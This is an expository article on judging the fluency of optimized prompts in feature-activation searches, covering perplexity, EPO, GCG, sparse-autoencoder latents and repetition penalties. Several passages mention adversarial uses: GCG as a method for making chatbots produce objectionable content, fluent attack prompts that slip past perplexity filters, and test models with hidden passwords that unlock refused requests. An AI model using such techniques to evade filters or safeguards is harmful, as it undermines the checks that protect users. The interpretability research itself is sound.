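# Judging the fluency of optimized prompts: self-perplexity, reference-model perplexity and human raters

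## Searching for text that activates a feature, and what "natural" means

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. As it reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, some of which rise when the text has a particular property, such as mentioning money or being in French. Researchers who want to know what makes one of these numbers rise can search existing text for passages that raise it. They can also have a computer write such text by changing a few words at a time and keeping the changes that raise the number. Optimizing only for that number usually produces gibberish, so researchers also score how natural the text is, using the model under study, a different model or a person. These scores do not always agree.

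### Tokens, features and activations

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, give two reasons for not using whole words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words. Also, new words keep appearing however much text one collects, so any fixed list of words would be incomplete. If the tokens include pieces of words, the model can represent a new word as a combination of existing tokens.

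For each token, the model computes an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. A feature is anything in that state that yields a single number per token, called its activation. The simplest feature is a neuron, which is one unit of the network. Another kind is a direction, which is a weighted sum over many units.

Neurons are hard to interpret because models seem to represent far more properties than they have neurons, using overlapping directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these properties. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal state from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one token. Each entry in the list corresponds to an SAE latent, which researchers hope represents a single property. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, write the list as $f(W_{enc}x +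 b_{enc})$, where $x$ is the internal state, $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned weights, and $f$ sets most entries to zero. The $i$-th entry is the activation of latent $i$.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that split the model's internal states into 425,984 latents across 26 layers. The split is only approximate, since the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained on that paper's prompts, depending on the layer.

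### Why search, when one could read

The standard way to interpret a latent is to run the model over a large text corpus and collect the passages where the latent activates most strongly. A person or, often, another language model then works out what the passages have in common. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model receives ten documents that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not, and writes a description. This method is hard to beat for surveying thousands of latents, because one pass over the corpus finds passages for all of them.

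What a feature seems to represent can depend on the corpus searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who searched only one of these corpora would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

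Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four corpora, the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in BERT's internal state looked as meaningful as neurons did. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. This is partly because each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English. BERT is an old model, and SAE latents exist partly to avoid this kind of confusion, but the limits of corpora remain. Cardoso and colleagues point out that if a topic and a language occur together in the corpus, a researcher cannot tell from the top passages which of the two the latent tracks.

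A search can find activating text beyond what a corpus contains. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports such a search on Pythia-12B, an open model. One neuron in the model's tenth layer responds to "for example" and "i.e.", which corpus passages would also reveal. The search also found the misspelling "exmaple", which is so rare that a scan would need a very large corpus to find it. Run-together forms such as "i.e. for example", which the search produced but the corpus did not supply, activate the neuron even more strongly. Among prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above those of the best passages from 500 million tokens.

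A corpus scan takes the same time for one feature as for thousands, but a search has to start afresh for each. Each search took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80. Searching therefore suits a researcher with only a few features, or with a newly found direction that has no table of top passages.

The optimized prompt (the text that the search returns) does not define the feature. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may be unrepresentative, and the neuron they studied supports this. Many unrelated prompts bring it to activations of up to 5, and it is mainly an "example" neuron only above 5.

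*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for such searches, gives four reasons for wanting fluent text as well as strong activation. Fluent inputs are more likely to turn up once a model is in use, harder to detect, more revealing about the mechanism inside the model, and more likely to represent a general pattern than a one-off accident. The practical aim is to find contexts that trigger bad behaviour before the model's users do.

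### Why the search needs a judge

The vast majority of word sequences are not good sentences, as Smith (2017) observes in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, and the same is true of token sequences. A search that only tries to raise an activation soon produces text that isn't fluent, because most of the available changes to a fluent prompt make it less fluent and nothing in the objective penalizes them. For one neuron in Pythia-12B's second layer, Thompson and colleagues found a prompt with activation 2.59 that reads "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", which is at least recognisable as a scrap of a document. Their strongest prompt for that neuron reached 6.71 and reads "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". To avoid prompts like the second one, the search needs to balance activation against some measure of naturalness. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt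 Optimization (EPO), uses a score from a language model.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

That score is the cross-entropy. For each token in the text, take the probability that the model gave it in view of the tokens before it, take minus the natural logarithm, and average over the text. The unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the result. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

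$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

Low values mean that the model found the text predictable. Suppose that two models read "The cat sat down", one token per word, and give these invented probabilities:

| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: minus log | Model B: probability | Model B: minus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
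| cat | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| sat | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| down | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 2.303 | | 1.609 |
| **Perplexity** | | 10 | | 5 |

A perplexity of 10 means that model A was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from ten equally likely ones. On the same sentence, model B was as uncertain as if it had five to pick from.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. The chapter *N-gram Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook compares three simple models trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On the same test articles, perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored the preceding words, 170 for the one that looked back one word, and 109 for the one that looked back two. The chapter warns that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

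If the feature under study is in model A, the sentence's perplexity of 10 under model A is its self-perplexity, the perplexity that the studied model computes. Its perplexity of 5 under model B is a reference-model perplexity. For simplicity, Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the studied model and to compute perplexity, so their published scores are self-perplexities.

For comparison, they also report that twelve-token snippets of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. That mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, which is high partly because a model has little context for predicting the first few tokens. They treat text below 6 nats, roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as reasonably within the range of the training text.

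That cut-off limits how many strings can count as fluent. A model's probabilities for all twelve-token strings add up to 1, so at most $1/p$ strings can have a probability of $p$ or more. A twelve-token string that averages 6 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-72}$, so at most $e^{72}$ strings, about 2 × 10³¹, can score 6 or better. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ strings of that length, so fewer than one in 10²⁵ meets the cut-off, even though 6 nats is a lenient standard.

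### Three things "natural" can mean

Researchers speak of "fluent", "natural" and "in-distribution" text as if these came to the same thing. There are at least three different properties here.

One meaning of "natural" is that the text resembles the training data of the model under study. Self-perplexity comes closest to measuring this, because training a language model consists largely of lowering its cross-entropy on the training text. But training data contains a lot of text that isn't prose. One of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for the "example" neuron is "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample", which looks like a spreadsheet's header row with a typo at the end. Its cross-entropy under Pythia-12B is 3.89 nats, almost exactly average for the Pile.

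Another sense of "natural" is likelihood in use, meaning that people will plausibly send the model this text. Users do not write like the training data. *N-gram Language Models* quotes a tweet, "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which uses features of African American English. A model trained only on the *Wall Street Journal* would assign the tweet a very low probability, but people often post text like this and many readers understand it easily.

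The last meaning of "natural" is easy to read. Smith suggests that a person would call a sentence good if it is grammatical, meaningful and fits its context, and Graham and colleagues describe fluency similarly, in terms of grammar, spelling, word choice and style. Any English speaker can read "The teapot resigned on Tuesday and sued the moon" at full speed, though it would need an odd context to fit into. The sentence is very unlikely to be in any model's training data, and no sensible forecast of what users will type would include it.

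Cross-entropy is a stand-in for all three. Graham and colleagues checked it against human judgment for the last of them. Most automatic fluency scores that work without a reference text agree poorly with human judgment, but on a subset of their own examples, human ratings rose as cross-entropy fell (a correlation of 0.94). They caution that a very low cross-entropy may only mean that the text repeats itself.

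### A judge for what?

Which property matters depends on what the prompt is for, and the four reasons in *ContextBench* favor different properties. Judging whether a prompt is "likelier to turn up in use" requires knowing what users write. Whether it is "harder to detect" depends on the detector, since a perplexity filter and a human moderator will let different things through. A prompt that is meant to be "more revealing of the mechanism" should arguably be close to the training data, since that is where the model acquired the feature, and it may not need to read well to a person.

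Cardoso and colleagues go further and doubt that interpreting a feature requires a fluency judge. Attackers who search for prompts that break a chatbot's safety training want fluent text partly to get past filters that block improbable inputs, but researchers studying a latent face no such filter. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to a plain search, human raters did not find the resulting prompts significantly easier to interpret.

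A fluency judge can be right for one purpose and wrong for another, even on the same model. Some of the tasks in *ContextBench* involve models with a hidden password that makes them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The passwords are five to eleven tokens long and vary in readability. A judge that rewards readable text is a sensible choice for showing a colleague what a latent responds to, but it would steer a search away from an unreadable password.

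## How a fluency score steers the search

EPO scores fluency as a number and subtracts a multiple of it from the activation. The size of that multiple largely determines which prompts the search keeps, though a judge can also influence the search before and after the subtraction.

### The objective

For a prompt $t$, Thompson and colleagues compute

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation, $H(t)$ is the mean cross-entropy per token, and $\lambda$ is the fluency weight. The weight works like a price, since it sets how much activation the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. At $\lambda = 0$ fluency does not count at all. At $\lambda = 10$, one nat is worth ten units of activation.

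How strongly a given $\lambda$ favors fluency depends on the scale of the feature's activations. Doubling every activation has the same effect on the search as halving $\lambda$. Cardoso and colleagues found that latents in later layers of Gemma-2-2B typically have much higher top activations than latents in earlier layers, so a weight that keeps prompts readable for a latent in layer 3 may have little effect for one in layer 25. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and they warn that other targets need different weights or rescaling.

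Since no single weight suits every feature, EPO uses eight at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale: 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 and 10. The user then picks a compromise from the prompts these weights produce.

Fluency penalties are older than EPO. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) list 2021 work by Guo and colleagues on attacking text models among the precedents for adding such penalties to a prompt search. They took their own penalty from a 2022 paper by Shi and colleagues on readable prompts, and measured fluency with the same model the prompts were meant for. Thompson and colleagues credit Shi's paper and a 2023 paper by Jones and colleagues for self-cross-entropy, which also measures fluency with the target model. EPO added the use of a range of penalty weights, whereas earlier methods fixed one weight in advance.

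### One step of the search

EPO starts from eight random prompts of twelve tokens each, one for each weight. Each step then goes as follows.

1. For each prompt, the program computes a gradient, which estimates how the objective would change if a different token stood at each position. To make this possible, it represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else.
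2. At each position, it shortlists the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. It makes 32 children of each prompt. Each child replaces one token, at a random position, with one from the shortlist.
4. It computes the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 children. Each of the eight weights then selects the child with the highest $L_\lambda$. Any child can fill any slot, and one child can fill several.

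With a single slot and $\lambda = 0$, this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding text that makes chatbots produce objectionable content.

A run scores 256 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 76,800 in all. It takes about 200 seconds, which is about 384 prompts a second. Some versions try more prompts. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) made 128 candidates for each of eight weights at each of 750 steps, or 768,000 in all, in a run of about five minutes.

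### When a swap pays

Suppose that a child $t'$ differs from its parent $t$ by one token. The child has the higher score if

$$f(t') - \lambda H(t') > f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

which rearranges to

$$f(t') - f(t) > \lambda\,[H(t') - H(t)].$$

The swap improves the objective if the gain in activation exceeds $\lambda$ times the rise in mean cross-entropy. If the swap makes the text more predictable, cross-entropy falls, and the child can score higher even with a lower activation. As Thompson and colleagues describe it, the selection step compares children only with each other, not with their parents, so a slot can end a step with a worse prompt than it had before.

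In their example with the target token "dog", the search raises an output of Pythia-12B instead of an internal feature. This output is the model's raw score (logit) for "dog" as the next token, minus the highest logit of any other token. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of $d$ means that "dog" is $e^d$ times as likely as the most likely other token. The search rejects any prompt containing "dog", because otherwise it often repeats the target.

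Two runs produced the frontier below. The cross-entropies are the logarithms of the published perplexities. The break-even weight is the gain in logit difference over the row above, divided by the rise in cross-entropy. Moving down to a row improves the overall score only if the weight on cross-entropy is below that row's break-even value.

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) | Break-even λ | Text |
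|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | 10.9 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | 5.1 | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your |
| 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 2.7 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | 0.71 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
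| 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | 0.33 | canine not running … shown standing1. > The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | 0.05 | canine reading Bh triv … The |

The top two prompts differ only in their last word. "Dog" is about a fifth as likely as its closest rival when the prompt ends in "a", and 2.6 times as likely when it ends in "your". Changing "a" to "your" adds 2.55 to the logit difference and 0.234 nats to the cross-entropy, which improves the combined score under all eight weights. The rise in cross-entropy totals 2.8 nats over twelve tokens, and all of it comes from the last word because no tokens follow it. Pythia-12B therefore gave "your" about a seventeenth of the probability it gave "a". A swap in the middle of a prompt would also change the probability of every token after it.

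Further down the table, giving up the same amount of fluency yields a much smaller gain. Replacing "is" with "and" adds 0.35 but loses half a nat of fluency, so it improves the overall score only when the fluency weight is below 0.71. The change in the last row adds just 0.05 and loses a full nat.

If these seven prompts were the only candidates, weights of 10 and 5.18 would select the one with perplexity 91. A weight of 2.68 would select the one at 94, weights of 1.39 and 0.72 would select the one at 208, and a weight of 0.37 would select the one at 341. The two smallest weights would select the one at 6,718. Some of these choices are near ties. None of the eight weights would select the first or the last prompt, but both belong on the Pareto frontier because no other prompt found beats them on activation and fluency together.

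The fluency weight also determines which prompt the search restarts from. Every 30 steps, EPO draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best under it and discards the other seven. On the "dog" frontier, this would nearly always keep one of the three prompts with perplexities from 91 to 208, so all later prompts, including the gibberish in the low-weight slots, would descend from a moderately fluent one. Thompson and colleagues report that ten steps after a restart, the prompts are typically better at every level of fluency than before it.

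Restarts exist because the inequality can trap the search. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Swapping in either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may add no activation, so the search rejects each swap, even though making them together might improve both fluency and activation. The result therefore depends heavily on luck, and in sixty runs on a single neuron, the best activation below 5 nats ranged from 0 to 8.6.

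Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty would lead to stronger activations by keeping the search out of dead ends in gibberish. They added the penalty to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, on 50 latents chosen to be mostly difficult. Higher weights lowered the activations across the whole set. Melamed and colleagues saw a similar effect when they searched for prompts that make a model respond as it does to a known prompt. The search without a fluency penalty found the closer match in about 70% of 100 cases, though the penalized prompts contained fewer strange tokens.

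Running eight weights together also has a drawback. Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents and found that GCG, optimizing six separate prompts, reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of them. They attribute this to EPO's shared pool of child prompts, which soon fills with small variations on one prompt. The "dog" frontier also looks repetitive, with three versions of the "animaux" prompt and three of "canine not running".

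### What counts as a high score

A perplexity of 208 would be very high for a modern language model reading a news article, but it is less unusual for a twelve-token snippet. Among Pile snippets of that length, one standard deviation above average is 4.8 nats (a perplexity of about 121), and Thompson and colleagues use a cut-off of 6 nats (a perplexity of 403). The three "animaux" prompts are within one standard deviation of the average, the next two are below the cut-off, and the last two are far above it.

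Graham and colleagues use a more permissive range in *ContextBench*. They report each method's strongest prompt that scores between 3 and 9 nats, or a perplexity of 20 to 8,103. They chose the range to match human-written text, and its lower limit screens out repetition. Taken at face value, the range would admit the "dog" prompt, which has a perplexity of 6,718 and which few readers would call fluent. The *ContextBench* scores and the "dog" prompt's score come from different models, though, so they are not strictly comparable.

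Short prompts get higher perplexity than long ones under the same model, because the hard-to-predict opening tokens make up more of the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, the first four tokens cost 9, 7, 5 and 4 nats and every later token costs 2.5. A twelve-token prompt then averages 3.75 nats, a perplexity of 43, while a hundred-token passage of the same quality averages 2.65 nats, a perplexity of 14. Thompson and colleagues measured how the Pile's average changes with length, and the yardstick above applies only at twelve tokens. Comparing an optimized snippet with a model's usual perplexity on whole documents makes the snippet look less fluent than it is.

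The probability of the first token can also distort the search. Shabalin and colleagues ran their version of EPO on latents in Google's Gemma 1 2B and found that their prompts often began with fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". The model gave these fragments unusually high probability as the first token of a text, so the fluency penalty favored them. To counter this, the researchers put the standard opening of a user's chat message before each prompt, which at least made the first tokens sensible.

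### Where a judge can act

The objective contains one fluency score, but the search can use a fluency judge at four points, and the output it needs from the judge depends on the point.

| Place | What the judge must supply | Amount in a standard EPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A derivative for every token in the studied model's vocabulary | 2,400 gradient computations |
| Proposing tokens | Likely next tokens, or rewritten text | None |
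| Selecting candidates | One score per prompt, quickly | 76,800 scores |
| Filtering and reporting | One score per finished prompt | Around ten scores |

Using the fluency score's gradient limits the choice of judge the most. EPO differentiates the whole objective, so the fluency score affects which 512 of roughly 50,000 tokens make the shortlist at each position. Only a model whose internals the researcher can access can supply that gradient, which rules out a person or a commercial chatbot. Thompson and colleagues note that an outside model must also split text into the same tokens as the studied one. AutoDAN, an attack method from 2023, calculates its fluency term separately from the gradient when it picks tokens. Thompson and colleagues think this is probably more reliable, but they preferred to avoid the extra setting it requires.

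It is doubtful that the shortlist helps much. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping one token for another is a large change. Cardoso and colleagues tried GCG's suggestions on 50 latents and found that swaps ranked low on the shortlist raised the activation almost as often as those ranked high, though the top ranks supplied more of the big improvements. The gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. They tested only activation, so it is unclear whether the gradient of the fluency term is equally noisy. The length of the shortlist does seem to affect fluency. In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, a shorter one gave faster progress but much less fluent prompts.

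The language model that judges fluency can also propose replacement tokens from its next-token probabilities, which requires no gradient. Shabalin and colleagues always draw replacements this way, and a fifth of the time they ignore the gradient shortlist. ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, builds its starting prompts from the model's predictions and uses those predictions in about half of its later steps. In such a search, the model shapes the prompts even if $\lambda$ is zero, because tokens to which it assigns low probability seldom become candidates.

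The proposer can be a different model. Graham and colleagues built one variant of EPO that sends its current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o every 50 steps and adds the rewritten versions to the pool. Another variant uses LLaDA, a model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, this variant freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest activation, plus some others chosen at random, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. Both variants can change several tokens at once, which avoids the problem of two-token words. They also add little overhead because the outside model runs only occasionally.

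Selection requires only one score per candidate, so in principle the judge could use any tokenizer. The difficulty is the number of candidates. If the studied model is the judge, scoring adds almost no computation, because the same pass gives both the activation and the token probabilities. Any other model needs a separate pass for every candidate. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 213 hours for a single run.

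The penalty does not have to stay constant during selection. In ADAPT it rises over time along an S-shaped curve:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the step at which the weight rises fastest, and $s$ sets how sharp the rise is. Fluency has little weight early on, while the search looks for prompts with high activation, and more weight once it has found some. The user can also set a threshold below which cross-entropy is not penalized, so that the search isn't pushed to make already acceptable text more predictable. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its fluency.

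Filtering finished prompts is the easiest job for a judge because there are only a few to score. Even a slow or expensive judge will do, including a panel of people. But a filter can only choose among prompts the search has already found. On *ContextBench*'s story task, where a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change a word the model later predicts, none of GCG's outputs fell between 3 and 9 nats, so the filter rejected them all, leaving nothing to compare.

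A filter can also change how methods compare. On 102 latents from Gemma-2-2B, the range of 3 to 9 nats kept 754 of EPO's 838 prompts but only 261 of the 612 that GPT-4o wrote without EPO's help, presumably because much of GPT-4o's prose was too predictable. GPT-4o's strongest prompt activated its latent 31.6 times as strongly as the best corpus example before filtering, but the strongest prompt left after filtering did so only twice as strongly as the best corpus example.

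## Repeated text and the repairs for it

Repeating a few words is one of the easiest ways to get a low perplexity. A string such as "velvet engine Tuesday velvet engine Tuesday" is meaningless, but if the repetition continues long enough, a language model will score it as more fluent than most ordinary text of the same length. A search that rewards low cross-entropy can therefore produce repetitive prompts, and the usual repairs have drawbacks.

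### Why each copy costs less

A word that has appeared in a text is likely to appear again. A news story that mentions an unusual surname will probably use it several more times, and a computer program reuses the names of its variables. A model can lower its cross-entropy on such text by giving more probability to tokens that have already appeared, so it learns to copy during training.

Copying relies partly on attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Vaidya and colleagues (2023), who found attention components that tend to copy, and Hiraoka and Inui (2024), who found neurons linked to repetition. Yao, Yang and colleagues also gave three models inputs like "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer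 contributed to predicting another "Jack" over "Jackson". The middle layers and the last one contributed most.

A long run of copies is stronger evidence than a short one that the next token will be another copy. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave models a noun repeated up to 30 times and recorded the probability of the same noun coming next. In all three models tested this way, including two from the Qwen2.5 family, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 20. EPO's prompts have only twelve tokens, so they would usually end while the probability was still rising.

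The effect depends on continuing the run. When Wang followed the copies with a full stop and a new clause, "The word I keep thinking about is", extra copies first raised and then lowered the probability of the repeated noun. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability peaked at 0.22 after three copies and fell to 0.07 after thirty. All 13 models in this second test showed a decline for the average word, though its size varied about fivefold. A search is therefore likely to lower perplexity more by extending an unbroken run than by writing a sentence that returns to the same word.

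Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt consists of "velvet engine Tuesday" four times over, with one token per word. The first three tokens are hard to predict and cost 6 nats each. The other nine cost 0.5 nats each, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61. Then

$$H = \frac{3 \times 6 + 9 \times 0.5}{12} \approx 1.88, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{1.88} \approx 6.5.$$

The nonsense prompt scores about 1.8 nats below the Pile average of 3.7. This difference counts as much as 1.8 units of activation at a fluency weight of 1 and 18 units at a weight of 10.

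### Adding copies to real text

Two papers from 2022 measured the effect by adding copies to human writing. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens and appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of each passage's last four tokens. A sound measure of quality should get worse, but perplexity under GPT2-large, a model from 2019, improved. It fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with ten copies, 10.7 with twenty and 8.1 with thirty. The paper reports these values as negative numbers so that higher scores are better.

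One passage from He and colleagues ends with the words "hard to miss." The first added copy of that phrase was only slightly more probable than the original, but the probability kept rising with later copies. They also tried a score based on RoBERTa, a model that predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, and that score improved with repetition too.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with GPT2-large on 2,786 Wikipedia texts. Adding twelve copies of the last ten tokens cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8, and perplexity did not rise for any text. Repeating entire texts two, three or four times also lowered it sharply.

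When Wang and colleagues added one extra copy of the last token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, perhaps because many of them end in a full stop and a second one is surprising. The average still fell from 412 to 235, but a few texts with extremely high perplexities dominate that average. With three extra copies, perplexity rose in only 25% of the texts, and with twelve, in fewer than 1%.

Both tests made the texts longer, which tends to lower perplexity even without repetition, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. EPO keeps prompt length fixed, so repetition can lower perplexity only by replacing improbable tokens with more predictable copies.

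Models newer than GPT2-large can also assign low perplexity to repetitive text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of a few machine-written continuations under OLMo2-13B. The two lowest belonged to a continuation made up of repetitions and a well-formed but very simple one. The highest belonged to a short, grammatical continuation that used "carrot" to describe a sound. These are only a few examples, but together with Wang's 2026 measurements they make it unlikely that better models have removed the problem.

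### Repetition in a feature search

Thompson and colleagues banned the target word from their "dog" prompts because repeating it would help a prompt in two ways. A run of "dog" makes the target, another "dog", the likely next token, and it also lowers the prompt's cross-entropy.

A ban is easy to write when the target is a known word, but for a neuron or an SAE latent, the researcher usually doesn't know which word to ban, because the search is meant to find that out.

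The 2024 experiments with EPO on Gemma 1 2B include a latent, number 8631, that responds to the word "quite". Some of the prompts that activated it most strongly were hard to read and contained little except "quite" repeated, so the researchers displayed prompts with lower activation and lower perplexity instead. The repetition probably arose because additional copies of "quite" raised the activation while adding little to the fluency penalty. The penalty itself is a less likely cause, since the prompts with lower perplexity were easier to read.

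### Penalties that count repeats

Software that generates text often includes a penalty to keep the model from looping. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives formulas for three common ones. Two of them, the repetition penalty and the presence penalty, make the same adjustment whether a token has appeared once or ten times. The third, the frequency penalty, grows with the count. If $x_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of times it has already appeared, the probability becomes

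$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/T - \beta c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T - \beta c_j)}$$

where $T$ controls how random the output is and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A growing penalty suits the problem because the saving from each copy also grows, at least for the first twenty or so.

A feature search scores whole prompts, so it needs a single number $R(t)$ for how repetitive a prompt is. The objective could then be

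$$L(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,[H(t) + \rho R(t)]$$

where $\rho$ is the weight on repetition. The simplest choice for $R$ carries over the frequency penalty: for each token, count its earlier occurrences in the prompt, and average the counts.

Other choices look at n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. One common rate is

$$R_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

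He et al. recommend reporting a repetition rate like this next to perplexity. In their test, the rate for 4-grams rose from 0.007 to 0.378 as perplexity fell, which would alert a reader that the improvement was false.

Yao and colleagues use a weighted rate. If $m_i$ is the number of times the $i$-th distinct n-gram appears,

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{i:\,m_i > 1} m_i^{\,w}}{\sum_i m_i^{\,w}}.$$

Raising $w$ gives more influence to n-grams that appear many times. In a test on 5,500 artificially repetitive texts, single tokens distinguished repetitive text from normal text better than n-grams of two to five tokens.

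*HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason in fewer words, uses the share of tokens that lie inside a repeated 3-gram.

### How heavy the penalty must be

Compare a repetitive prompt $r$ with an ordinary prompt $o$ that has the same activation. The ordinary prompt gets the better score if $H(o) + \rho R(o) < H(r) + \rho R(r)$, which rearranges to

$$\rho > \frac{H(o) - H(r)}{R(r) - R(o)}.$$

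The numerator is the reduction in cross-entropy due to repetition, and the denominator is the difference in measured repetition. The repetitive prompt is the "velvet engine Tuesday" example, at 1.88 nats. The ordinary prompt is "the cost of the repairs to the roof of the house.", which we assume has the Pile average of 3.7 nats per token. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, both prompts have twelve tokens.

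| Measure of repetition | "velvet engine Tuesday" × 4 | "the cost of the repairs…" | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of earlier occurrences | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| Weighted single-token rate, w = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| 4-gram rate | 0.67 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Share of tokens in repeated 3-grams | 1.00 | 0 | 1.8 |

These weights are higher than is usual in text generation. *LZ Penalty* (2025) tests frequency penalties from 0 to 1.0. At a weight of 1.0 on earlier occurrences, the nonsense prompt would total about 3.4 nats and the sentence about the roof about 4.3, so the search would still select the nonsense prompt.

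Putting $\rho R$ inside the brackets matters when a search uses several fluency weights, as EPO does. A separate weight for the repetition penalty outside the brackets would have to be at least $\lambda\rho$. For the first measure in the table, that minimum ranges from 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 to 20 when $\lambda$ is 10, so any single weight would be too weak for some of EPO's eight slots or stronger than necessary for others.

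The calculation changes if repetition also raises the activation. If the repetitive prompt has an activation higher by $\Delta$, the condition becomes

$$\rho > \frac{H(o) - H(r) + \Delta/\lambda}{R(r) - R(o)}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and the first measure, the break-even weight is 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 10 but 12.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A penalty that only offsets the reduction in perplexity would therefore leave strings of "quite" in the low-$\lambda$ slots. Suppressing those too would take a much heavier penalty, and it is not clear that researchers should do so, because the extra activation is information about the feature.

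### The cost to ordinary text

The sentence about the roof is ordinary English, but it uses "the" four times and "of" twice, and its count of earlier occurrences is 39% of the nonsense prompt's. A penalty on this count therefore pushes the search towards prompts with fewer articles and prepositions, which may read like headlines or lists of keywords.

Penalizing longer n-grams leaves common words alone, but it also misses some real repetition, such as "Quite warm, quite late, quite loud", which contains no repeated 3-gram. Wang and colleagues suggest penalizing both n-gram counts and consecutive occurrences of the same expression. A penalty on consecutive occurrences alone would catch "quite quite quite" and leave the sentence about the roof untouched, but it would also miss the "quite warm" example.

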